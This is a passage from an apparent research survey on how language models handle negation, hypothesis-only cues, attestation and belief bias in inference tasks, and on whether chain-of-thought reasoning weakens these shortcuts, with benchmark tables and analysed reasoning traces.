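Reasoning helped GPT-4 much more with the clauses without negation. On the position set, GPT-4 came within 6 points of its standard score, even though five repeated clauses should be more distracting than one. So distraction alone does not explain its errors on the negation set. The disputed clauses may explain some of them, especially if reasoning led GPT-4 to check whether the premise contains anything about history.

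A closer control is the part of the position set where the repeated clauses come at the end of the hypothesis, as the negated clauses do. Yuan and colleagues don't say which prompt they used for the scores by position, but the averages are close to the zero-shot CoT results. GPT-4 scored 71.2% on these items, 13 points higher than on the negation set. For the other seven models, the average difference was less than one point, so there is little sign that negation itself caused their errors under CoT.

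The models' answers give more direct evidence of the shortcut. Under direct prompting, Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4 and LLaMA2-Chat-13B answered "contradiction" more often on the negation set. But LLaMA2-Chat-13B was as accurate there as on the standard set, so accuracy alone would have hidden the shift. It answered "entailment" too often on ordinary items, so a push towards "contradiction" may have corrected some errors while causing others. There is no matching breakdown for CoT, so we can't tell whether reasoning made these models less likely to answer "contradiction".

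The evidence that reasoning helps is stronger when both prompts contain exemplars. The next table gives accuracy with three MNLI exemplars, first without and then with written reasoning.

| Model | Standard set | Position set | Negation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9 → 83.0% | 69.7 → 74.7% | 49.7 → 67.3% |
| Gemini-Pro | 77.9 → 72.4% | 55.3 → 59.4% | 45.6 → 63.2% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.8 → 70.9% | 53.7 → 57.9% | 45.2 → 58.5% |
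| Average of all eight models | 60.0 → 63.8% | 50.0 → 53.5% | 43.9 → 51.8% |

With plain exemplars, average accuracy was 6 points lower on the negation set than on the position set, but with written reasoning the difference was less than 2 points. GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro each gained almost 18 points on the negation set while doing slightly worse on ordinary items, so a general improvement cannot explain the gain. Each prompt had only three random exemplars, and different ones might have given a smaller effect.

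Yuan and colleagues also added negated clauses to sentences in a sentiment test, where a model decides whether a text is positive or negative. Under direct prompting, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 8.0 points, and the models answered "negative" more often. This task has no premise, so lower word overlap can't be the cause. But most of the losses were small, and GPT-4 still scored 90.2%.

### Exemplars with explanations

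He et al. tested X-ICL, and Honda and Oka tested X²-ICL, on two further sets. Both methods add explanations to the exemplars in the prompt. ST contains stress-test items of the kind that Naik et al. introduced. NaN, by Truong et al. (2022), covers negation that applies to only part of a clause, as in "not all of the guests". The model has to interpret the negation in NaN but should ignore it in the negation stress test.

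The table gives He and colleagues' results for plain exemplars, exemplars with human-written explanations, and exemplars with explanations that ChatGPT wrote after seeing samples.

| Model | ST: plain / human / ChatGPT | NaN: plain / human / ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 44.4 / 51.7 / 55.2% | 55.0 / 58.6 / 62.4% |
| Zephyr 7B | 60.5 / 57.0 / 69.3% | 65.7 / 62.0 / 67.7% |
| Vicuna 30B | 58.7 / 57.3 / 64.8% | 61.4 / 64.2 / 66.3% |
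| Llama 2 70B | 58.8 / 55.7 / 63.1% | 61.5 / 62.4 / 65.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 62.1 / 65.7 / 73.3% | 70.0 / 70.5 / 73.1% |

ChatGPT's explanations raised all five models' scores on both sets, by an average of 8.2 points on ST and 4.4 on NaN. Human-written explanations lowered three models' ST scores. Since ST has a single overall score, we can't tell how much of any gain came from items with negation.

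The next table gives the results of Honda and Oka, whose X²-ICL exemplars argue for every possible label.

| Model | ST: plain / X-ICL / X²-ICL | NaN: plain / X-ICL / X²-ICL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.3 / 81.5 / 82.4% | 76.0 / 78.3 / 78.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.3 / 83.4 / 85.6% | 75.4 / 77.2 / 76.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.5 / 80.8 / 82.5% | 74.3 / 76.0 / 76.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 74.3 / 78.2 / 80.2% | 74.2 / 78.5 / 77.7% |
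| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 66.0 / 67.4 / 68.1% | 64.7 / 69.4 / 70.5% |

Giving a single explanation and arguing for every label each raised accuracy on NaN by about 3 points on average, although arguing for every label had helped more on HANS. Four of the five models scored between 74% and 79% on NaN whatever the exemplars contained, so the explanations did not fix most of the errors.

### When the model should not ignore the negation

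*ScoNe* (She et al., 2023) introduces a test in which ignoring negation gives the right answer in some cases and the wrong answer in others, depending on the negation's scope, which is the part of the sentence it applies to. "The cowboy fell off a horse" doesn't entail "The cowboy fell off a racehorse", because it may have been another kind of horse. The label changes when a single negation applies to the horse, so "The cowboy did not fall off a horse" does entail "The cowboy did not fall off a racehorse".

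A negation that applies to "horse" can change whether a sentence entails the same sentence about a racehorse, but a negation elsewhere doesn't. "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse" leaves open whether he fell off a racehorse, because "not" applies only to his fear. Two negations that both apply to the horse cancel out. She et al. wrote six versions of each of 1,202 examples, with zero, one or two negations in different places, and each version is labeled entailment or neutral.

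The tests used two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The direct prompt asked whether the hypothesis was "definitely true". The reasoning prompt asked for a detailed explanation and supplied its opening words, "Let's think logically step by step". The table gives accuracy for text-davinci-003, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Version | No exemplars | With exemplars | A rule that ignores negation |
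|---|---|---|---|
| No negation | 69 → 90% | 98 → 99% | 100% |
| One negation that does not affect the label | 90 → 88% | 96 → 97% | 100% |
| Two negations that do not affect the label | 70 → 94% | 94 → 98% | 100% |
| Two negations that cancel out | 51 → 72% | 83 → 89% | 100% |
| One negation that changes the label | 62 → 52% | 51 → 69% | 0% |
| One that changes the label and one that does not | 42 → 46% | 40 → 43% | 0% |

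Without exemplars, reasoning raised overall accuracy from 64% to 73%, but nearly all the gain came from versions where the model could ignore negation. Where a single negation changed the label, accuracy fell to near chance. With exemplars, reasoning improved accuracy on those items, but accuracy remained below chance, at 43%, when the sentence also contained an irrelevant negation. The paper's text gives this last figure as 48%, but only 43% fits the overall accuracy of 82%.

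The setup of the comparison with exemplars even favours reasoning. In the reasoning prompt, the two solved examples had the same arrangement of negations as the test item, and their explanations showed the same inference with "pizza" and "food". The direct prompt used the same four examples for every item. A user would not normally know which arrangement to expect, so the reasoning scores may be higher than they would be in ordinary use.

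For text-davinci-002, reasoning mainly changed which items the model got wrong. With exemplars, its accuracy rose from 38% to 74% on items where one negation changed the label, but fell from 99% to 73% on items with no negation. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 72% to 71%.

These errors are the opposite of those caused by the negation shortcut. A model that follows the shortcut reacts to a negation it should ignore, while text-davinci-003 often ignored a negation that changed the label. Prompting a model to give less weight to negation words might therefore help on the stress test but hurt on ScoNe.

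She et al. also showed that text-davinci-003 could handle negation in ordinary text. They gave it 74 sets of short, unfinished stories. In one set, Glen either is or is not a fan of learning math and finds out he has to take calculus. The model had to finish the story to fit his attitude. The prompts did not ask for reasoning, and the model succeeded in 92% of cases without exemplars and 95% with them. Its failures on the inference items thus seem to come partly from the format of the task.

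### Questions with "not"

In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) found much larger gains from reasoning on NeQA, a set of negated questions with two answer choices. In one item, the question is what the capital of Azerbaijan is not, and the choices are "baku" and "kidnapped". The correct answer can be absurd, as it is here, so the test mainly measures whether the model rejects the answer to the question without the negation. The experiments used 100 questions that larger models answered better than smaller ones before the negation was added.

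Without exemplars or reasoning, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 54% for the smallest version to 33% for the largest, a pattern called inverse scaling. The next table covers three versions of GPT-3 with further training on instructions (the Text Series) and the largest model from each of three families.

| Model | No exemplars | Plain exemplars | Exemplars with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci | 33% | 22% | 65% |
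| Text Series davinci | 31% | 9% | 89% |
| Text Series davinci-v2 | 56% | 79% | 98% |
| Text Series davinci-v3 | 71% | 80% | 98% |
| Cohere xlarge | 38% | 8% | 75% |
| Jurassic jumbo | 49% | 45% | 51% |

Exemplars without reasoning made several models worse, while exemplars with reasoning brought five of the six well above chance. With reasoning, accuracy did not grow with size in the Jurassic family, whose three sizes scored 49%, 53% and 51%, all within chance variation on 100 questions. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that accuracy grew with size in every family.

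They explain inverse scaling by splitting the task into two skills. Let *a* be accuracy on the original questions and *s* the probability that the model treats a negated question differently from the original. The model is right if it knows the original answer and reverses it, or if it has the original answer wrong and doesn't reverse it:

$$\text{accuracy} = a \cdot s + (1-a)(1-s)$$

When *s* is near zero, accuracy is about 1 − *a*, so knowing more answers lowers the score, but when *s* is high, knowing more raises it. The formula helps explain trends but doesn't predict individual scores well. Text Series davinci answered 88% of the original questions correctly. With a short hint in the prompt, it could tell negated questions from original ones 94% of the time, which corresponds to *s* = 0.88. The formula gives 79% for these values, but the model scored only 49% with the hint.

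Detecting the negation was apparently not enough for this model to choose the other answer. With written reasoning, it can first find the original answer and then reject it. This may be why reasoning helped so much more on NeQA than on ScoNe. A ScoNe item requires the model to work out which words a negation applies to and how it affects "horse" and "racehorse", and its explanation can easily get this wrong.

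### Negation in newer models

Newer models still make the kind of error that NeQA tests for. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models open-ended questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" after checking that they could answer the original question, without "not". The models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, with rates of 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it.

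To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues examined the internal processing of four smaller open models. A negation weakened the components that retrieve the original answer ("Madrid") and strengthened others that favour an alternative of the same type ("Paris"). If the original answer had strong support, this suppression could be too weak. Written reasoning might avoid the problem, because a model that first writes "Madrid" can then exclude it. The experiment doesn't test this, because it compares original questions with negated ones, not direct answers with reasoned ones.

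Other recent tests show large differences between models and between forms of negation. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from general statements that allow exceptions. Most models with overall scores above 90% handled negation reliably, but without exemplars, GPT-4o models scored at or below chance on three of the patterns that involve it. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), accuracy changed greatly when a negative prefix replaced "not", although the meaning was the same. A test that uses only "not" may therefore misjudge how well a model handles negation in general.

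## Answering from the hypothesis alone

Negation is one of many cues in a hypothesis, and the hypothesis-only test measures how well all of them together predict the label. Researchers train a classifier on labeled hypotheses without their premises, then test it on new hypotheses, also without premises. They compare its accuracy with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent label. A large gain over that baseline means labels that should depend on the premise can be predicted from the hypotheses alone.

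Gururangan and colleagues ran the test on SNLI and MNLI with a simple text classifier. In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran it on ten datasets with a neural network. The network beat the baseline on six, with by far the largest relative gains on the two where crowd workers had written the hypotheses. The table omits three datasets on which the network only matched the baseline, as it did on SICK.

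| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI | Crowd workers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates about the participants in an event | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and their answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Automatic replacement of words | 61.1% | 57.5% |
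| SICK | Rules for editing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |

To find giveaway words, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word *w* occurs with a label *l*:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(w, l)}{\mathrm{count}(w)}$$

In SNLI, the label was contradiction for 100% of hypotheses containing "Nobody" and 88% of those containing "sleeping", neutral for 93% of those containing "tall", and entailment for 90% of those containing "instrument".

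In other datasets, grammar or general knowledge can reveal the label. Automatic replacement in FN+ produced many ungrammatical sentences, such as "That is the way the system creations", and these were usually not entailed. Poliak and colleagues checked 100 hypotheses that their model had labelled correctly. Of the 50 that were entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of the 50 that were not. In SPR, the model could use general knowledge without a premise to label "Experts were sentient" as entailed and "The campaign was sentient" as not entailed. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of bias, since knowing that experts are sentient is part of understanding language.

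### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models can now write hypotheses in place of crowd workers, but their hypotheses contain even stronger cues to the label. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B a third of SNLI's training premises and almost the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. Each row of the table is a training set, and each column gives accuracy on one test set.

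| Training hypotheses | SNLI | Llama 2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (human) | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

A classifier trained only on hypotheses written by SNLI's annotators did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on new ones by the same annotators. GPT-4 therefore seems to write hypotheses much as the annotators did, but more predictably. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the GPT-4 labels they checked, a slightly higher rate than for SNLI, so poor labels don't explain the result.

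*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) lists the most common words that occur with one label at least 80% of the time. Some appear below.

| Writer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Humans, least, activity | tall, sad, first | sleeping, Nobody, couch |
| GPT-4 | person, outdoors, individual | friends, enjoying, practicing | swimming, pool, sleeping |
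| Llama 2 | person, People, outdoors | Someone, trying, fun | celebrity, actually, cat |
| Mistral | There, outdoors, three | may, trying, friends | sitting, bench, not |

GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in its training hypotheses, about 44,500 of which were contradictions. A classifier that used only ten words scored above 60% on each of the three model-written datasets but barely beat the baseline on SNLI. Some words that gave away the label, such as "Someone", came from the examples in the instructions, which the models tended to copy.

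These results concern how models write hypotheses and do not show that GPT-4 treats "swimming" as a sign of contradiction when it judges a hypothesis written by someone else. But training a model on model-written data, or taking exemplars from it, introduces stronger hypothesis cues than SNLI contains.

### Whether a model with the premise ignores it

A 69% hypothesis-only score shows that the dataset's hypotheses contain cues to the label, not that ordinary NLI models ignore the premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference. The hypothesis-only classifier is a separate model, which had to learn these cues because it had nothing else to learn from. A model with access to both sentences may have learned to compare them.

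Nor does it help to delete the premise from an ordinary model's input. If the model still gives the same answer, it may be ignoring the premise, or it may be reacting unpredictably to a kind of input that it has never seen. Elazar and colleagues instead replace the premise with one from another item. For example, they pair "The other men were shuffled around" with "The dog barked". Two unrelated sentences are almost always neutral, so a model that first answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer:

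$$\text{attentiveness} = \frac{\text{answers that change after the swap}}{\text{original answers of "entailment" or "contradiction"}}$$

In a manual check of 50 swapped pairs from each dataset, the original answer had become wrong in all the NLI pairs. In this test, reliance on the hypothesis varied mainly with the dataset. GPT-3 became less attentive as the prompt included more exemplars, although its ordinary accuracy rose. Adding swapped pairs to the training data or the exemplars often made models more attentive.

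A model can get a high attentiveness score and still use a shortcut such as word overlap. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the premise and hypothesis share most of their words would change that answer after most premise swaps, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. The test can therefore show that a model uses the premise, but not that it uses it correctly.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) made more careful changes by hand. They took items that a hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly and edited the context so that a different label became correct. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, could still use the new context to move away from the label the cues suggested, even though its training data was full of such cues. Their evidence covers one model and two datasets, while Elazar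 and colleagues' wider test found that some models do rely on the hypothesis.

Researchers can also divide an existing test set. Gururangan and colleagues labelled the items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right as Easy and the rest as Hard, then tested three models that read both the premise and the hypothesis. These were DA and ESIM, which also appeared in the original HANS experiments, and DIIN, another model of that period.

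| Model | SNLI: all / Easy / Hard | MNLI: all / Easy / Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DA | 84.7 / 92.4 / 69.4% | 72.0 / 85.3 / 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8 / 92.6 / 71.3% | 74.1 / 86.2 / 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5 / 93.4 / 72.7% | 77.0 / 87.6 / 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis and owe most of their success to the Easy items. But Easy items supply 73% of DA's correct answers, not much more than their 67% share of SNLI's test set. A model that used only the classifier's cues would get nearly every Hard item wrong, so a model that gets about 70% of them right must rely largely on the premise. The gap of 20 points or more between Easy and Hard items suggests that the cues also help, though Hard items may be more difficult for other reasons too.

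### Explanations on items where the cues mislead

A model that answers from the hypothesis alone tends to be wrong on two later test sets, PICD and PISP. He et al. used both to test X-ICL, in which the exemplars include explanations of their labels. The table gives accuracy with plain exemplars, then with exemplars that include explanations ChatGPT wrote after seeing human samples. SNLI is included for comparison because the cues in its hypotheses usually point to the right label. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

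| Model | SNLI | PICD | PISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 → 61.8% | 58.2 → 59.2% | 23.0 → 47.6% |
| Zephyr 7B | 67.1 → 74.2% | 64.8 → 70.0% | 48.4 → 65.6% |
| Vicuna 30B | 65.2 → 65.0% | 67.1 → 61.6% | 50.9 → 65.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.3 → 74.2% | 67.6 → 70.6% | 48.5 → 55.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 71.9 → 75.5% | 64.0 → 76.9% | 51.2 → 75.5% |
| Average | 66.7 → 70.1% | 64.3 → 67.7% | 44.4 → 62.1% |

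Explanations raised the average PISP score by almost 18 points but the SNLI score by only 3.5, so a general improvement at NLI can't account for most of the PISP gain. This is some of the best evidence that written reasoning weakens a shortcut. On PICD, the average gain was no larger than on SNLI, but the models also had less to correct, because with plain exemplars they did almost as well on PICD as on SNLI. Vicuna's loss on PICD is uncertain, since its score with explanations varied widely across sets of exemplars.

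With plain exemplars, Mistral scored 23% on PISP, below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so something was leading it to the wrong answer. The exemplars may be the cause, since they came from SNLI, where the hypothesis cues are strong. He et al. do not report scores without exemplars, so the explanations may have removed a bias that the plain exemplars introduced rather than one the model already had.

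The type of explanation also affected accuracy. On PISP, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 75.5% with explanations that ChatGPT wrote with samples to follow, but only 61.7% with those it wrote without seeing samples and 59.3% with human-written ones. On PICD, human-written explanations lowered accuracy for every model except GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Honda and Oka repeated the PISP test with newer models and added X²-ICL, whose exemplars argue for every possible label.

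| Model | PISP: plain / X-ICL / X²-ICL | SNLI: plain / X-ICL / X²-ICL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.9 / 81.4 / 83.8% | 91.0 / 90.0 / 90.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.7 / 78.2 / 80.3% | 89.8 / 85.7 / 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.9 / 75.3 / 83.7% | 87.2 / 84.7 / 84.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 71.6 / 76.1 / 78.4% | 85.5 / 90.0 / 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 62.7 / 67.3 / 68.7% | 59.6 / 63.2 / 66.1% |

Arguing for every label raised PISP accuracy by 6 to 11 points for four of the five models. Every model except DeepSeek-R1-8B also did worse on SNLI than with plain exemplars. A model that stopped using hypothesis cues would show this pattern, because those cues help on SNLI and cause errors on PISP. But Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 7 points on SNLI and gained nothing on PISP, so the method seems only to have made NLI harder for that model.

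Better-chosen exemplars did not have the same effect. When Honda and Oka retrieved exemplars similar to the test item and included no explanations, GPT-4o scored 80.0% on PISP and Phi-4 scored 71.5%. They tested a short instruction to think step by step only on ANLI, so these results don't show whether it would help on PISP.

### Familiar hypotheses

A prompted model can also answer from the hypothesis alone because of the attestation bias described earlier, which makes it affirm familiar hypotheses regardless of the premise. Since this bias comes from pretraining, removing words like "nobody" from an NLI dataset would not prevent it.

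To measure the bias, McKenna and colleagues, in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, first asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, without a premise. They then compared how often the model answered "entailment" when it had affirmed the hypothesis and when it had not:

$$P(\text{entailment} \mid \text{attested}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{entailment} \mid \text{not attested})$$

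Models could answer "entailment" more often for hypotheses they had affirmed because hypotheses that follow from their premises may also happen to be well-known facts. A second comparison therefore used random premises, which made "entailment" the wrong answer. The models still gave that answer more often for hypotheses they had affirmed. Like the test by Elazar and colleagues, this experiment keeps a premise in the prompt, so it is direct evidence that prompted models let the hypothesis override the premise.

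Researchers have tried to reduce the bias by preventing models from recognising familiar facts. Some added counterfactual examples, and others replaced names with general types. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) takes the opposite approach. It has the model generate several factual alternatives to the original question, then uses the model's answers to them as extra evidence. Like CoT, this makes the model write more before the final decision, but the extra text consists of other examples rather than an analysis of the original pair.

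### Believable conclusions

Psychologists have long studied a similar error in people called belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is plausible. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models for it with 160 syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one, the premises are that all things with an engine need oil and that cars need oil, and the conclusion is that cars have engines. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. In another, the conclusion that whales walk is false but follows from the premises, which include the false claim that all mammals walk.

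Each syllogism has one label for validity and another for believability. Poddar and colleagues call an item congruent if the labels agree (valid and believable, or invalid and unbelievable) and incongruent if they conflict. They measure belief bias as the difference in accuracy:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{congruent}} - A_{\text{incongruent}}$$

The average difference was 10.8 points, and 12 of the 14 models had a positive one. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, a reasoning model, had one of the largest, at 28.0 points, while the Instruct version of the same model had −7.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B, which are also reasoning models, had differences of less than 1.5 points. The two Qwen results look as if training a model to reason could make it much more prone to belief bias, but the measure has a flaw. The published totals imply the following numbers of items:

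| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

Most congruent items are invalid and most incongruent items are valid. A model that answers "incorrect" to everything therefore gets 64 of the 82 congruent items right but only 20 of the 78 incongruent ones, and would show an apparent belief bias of 52 points. To correct for this, the last column of the next table gives the difference expected from a model that accepts valid and invalid arguments at the same respective rates as the tested model, but whose answers don't depend on believability. This expected difference is calculated from the published precision and recall.

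| Model | Congruent | Incongruent | Difference | Expected without belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | +28.0 | +30 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 75.5% | 83.4% | −7.9 | −10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.0% | 82.5% | +12.5 | +2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | −25 |

The 28 points for Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking are about what its answering habit alone would produce. It accepted only 42.8% of the valid syllogisms and almost none of the invalid ones. The scoring may have contributed, because it counted a tie between "correct" and "incorrect" over repeated samples as "invalid", and would have done the same for a set of samples with no readable answer.

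Across all 14 models, answering habits would produce an average difference of about 7 points, leaving about 4 of the observed 10.8 points unexplained. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemma 3, about 10 points remain unexplained. The remainder could come from belief bias or from how the conclusions are labelled. Half of the syllogisms use invented words such as "blargs", and their conclusions count as unbelievable even though nobody has a belief about blargs.

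The study shows little about chain-of-thought prompting because its chain-of-thought prompt added "Think through step by step" but still required a one-word reply. A model without built-in thinking therefore couldn't write out its reasoning. As one would expect, the results hardly differed. Out of 6,720 comparisons, only the direct prompt led to the right answer in 389, and only the chain-of-thought prompt did in 374.

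Poddar and colleagues also conclude that the models judge plausibility poorly, based on an average score of 56.2%. They computed this score by comparing the models' answers about validity with the believability labels, and never asked the models about plausibility. A model that judged every argument's validity perfectly would score 51% on this measure.

### Reasoning with part of the input withheld

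Written reasoning might strengthen a hypothesis-only shortcut, because it lets a model work out what the missing part of the input probably was. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions. Twelve models received either the full item or only the answer choices, and were told to use "any strategy necessary". In each case, they answered either directly or after reasoning. The test used 1,000 items each from ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects).

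Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the full item, and in 15 when they saw only the choices. Without the question, all the models still scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% of the ARC items right. When Balepur and colleagues raised GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its reasoning became longer but its choices-only accuracy rose only slightly.

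On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini and two other models scored about the same with and without the question when they answered directly, so their scores with the question might have come from cues in the choices. When they reasoned before answering, they scored clearly higher with the question than without it, which suggests that reasoning helped them use the question more than it helped them exploit the choices.

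The researchers also read 180 of the reasoning texts that three models wrote for ARC, to see how the models chose an answer. Sometimes the models relied on a superficial cue, for example by picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options, noticed what the options had in common, or guessed the missing question and answered it. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where it chose the correct answer and 9% of the cases where it chose a wrong one. Models also used fewer superficial cues when they answered correctly.

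One item shows how a model can answer from a superficial cue. The question was which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, the correct answer, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

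None of these experiments withholds the premise of an NLI item and compares direct answers with reasoned ones. Such a test might be hard to interpret. Given only the hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", a reasoning model could infer that the premise was probably a photo caption and that captions rarely state a purpose, so "neutral" is a good guess. Guessing well in this way would not show that the model ignores a premise when it has one. Swapping the premise, with the model's thinking on and then off, would test more directly whether the model uses it.

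## What the written reasoning reveals about the shortcut

An accuracy score shows how often a model makes errors, but not how they arise. Written reasoning may show where the model replaces "the manager near the professor" with "the professor", or it may look sound and still end in the wrong label. It may also omit whatever determined the answer, so researchers have to test how far they can trust it.

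### Two places where a cue can enter

A model could write many different analyses of the same sentence pair, so the probability of a label is a sum over all of them. Honda and Oka write this as an integral, but because an analysis is a string of tokens, a sum is enough:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(y \mid r, x)\, p(r \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the input, *r* is the written reasoning and *y* is the label. A cue can affect the reasoning or the choice of label given that reasoning. Word overlap may make a faulty analysis more likely, which changes *p(r | x)*. It may also make the model more likely to answer "entailment" even when the analysis is sound, which changes *p(y | r, x)*.

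The two problems can produce the same score. Suppose that a model writes a sound analysis with probability *s*, and gives the right label with probability *a* after a sound analysis and *b* after a faulty one:

$$\text{accuracy} = s \cdot a + (1 - s) \cdot b$$

| Invented model | Sound analyses (*s*) | Right label after a sound analysis (*a*) | Right label after a faulty one (*b*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
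| Often misreads the sentences | 60% | 100% | 10% | 64% |
| Often departs from its analysis | 90% | 70% | 10% | 64% |

The first model would improve if it analysed sentences better, and the second if it followed its own analyses more often.

The formula does not identify causes inside the model. A cue might make the model favour "entailment" from the start and then write an analysis to fit that label. The error would appear in *p(r | x)*, just as it would if the model had misread the sentence.

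### Two traces, step by step

Yuan and colleagues print Gemini-Pro's full reasoning trace for the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers".

| Step | Content | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeats the premise | Correct |
| 2 | Claims that the hypothesis "simply restates the same idea" | **First error:** the manager made the recommendation |
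| 3 | Calls the sentences "syntactically identical" and infers that they have the same meaning | Wrong |
| 4 | Concludes that the premise entails the hypothesis | Follows from steps 2 and 3 |

The reasoning leaves out the manager after step 1. The conclusion follows from the earlier steps, so the error is in those steps and not in the move from them to the answer. The shortcut is nearly explicit in step 3, which uses the matching words as a reason for the label.

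Mueller and colleagues print the second trace, which is for the premise "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and the hypothesis "The lawyer advised the actor".

| Step | Content | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The subject of the first sentence is the lawyer | Correct, but the subject of a passive sentence is not the one who acts |
| 2 | The subject of the second sentence is the actor | **First error:** it is the lawyer |
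| 3 | The verb of the first sentence is "advised" | Wrong: it is "was advised" |
| 4 | The verb of the second sentence is "was advised" | Wrong: it is "advised" |
| 5 | The answer is "Yes" | Wrong label |

It is less clear whether this answer departs from the analysis. If the model compares only the subjects, the answer should be "No", because they differ. But steps 1 to 4 describe one sentence in which the lawyer advised someone and another in which the actor was advised. With the missing names filled in, these become "The lawyer advised the actor" and "The actor was advised by the lawyer", which mean the same thing. On that reading, "Yes" is correct for these two sentences, but they are not the pair the model was given.

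The model may have failed partly because its analysis identifies the grammatical subject, whereas the exemplar in the prompt identifies the agent, the one who performs the action. The agent is the actor in the premise and the lawyer in the hypothesis, so identifying both correctly would have pointed directly to "No".

### Three types of error

Yuan and colleagues identify three types of error in the models' step-by-step answers. In distraction, irrelevant text draws the analysis away from the content. In disguised comprehension, the model replaces a word or structure with a similar one that has a different meaning. In a logical fallacy, the model oversimplifies an inference. The paper shows one example of each.

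| Type | Premise → hypothesis | First error in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | "Red is red" five times, then "Look, there's a legend here." → See, there is a well known hero here. | Describes the premise as nothing but repetitions of "red is red" |
| Disguised comprehension | The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers. → The managers introduced the bankers. | Turns the premise into "some doctors believed that the managers introduced the bankers" |
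| Logical fallacy | The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor. → The judge knew the lawyer. | Lists the hypothesis among the facts that the premise establishes |

The example of disguised comprehension contains a second error. Even if the doctors believed that the managers introduced the bankers, they could be mistaken. The analysis describes the introduction as "possible" and then concludes that it is true. Correcting only the misread word order would not make the reasoning sound.

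The other two examples have debatable labels. "Legend" can mean a story rather than a hero, so "neutral" is defensible in the first, but the model reached it by overlooking the relevant sentence. The example of a logical fallacy comes from the disputed HANS template with verbs such as "knew", but its analysis is circular whichever label is right.

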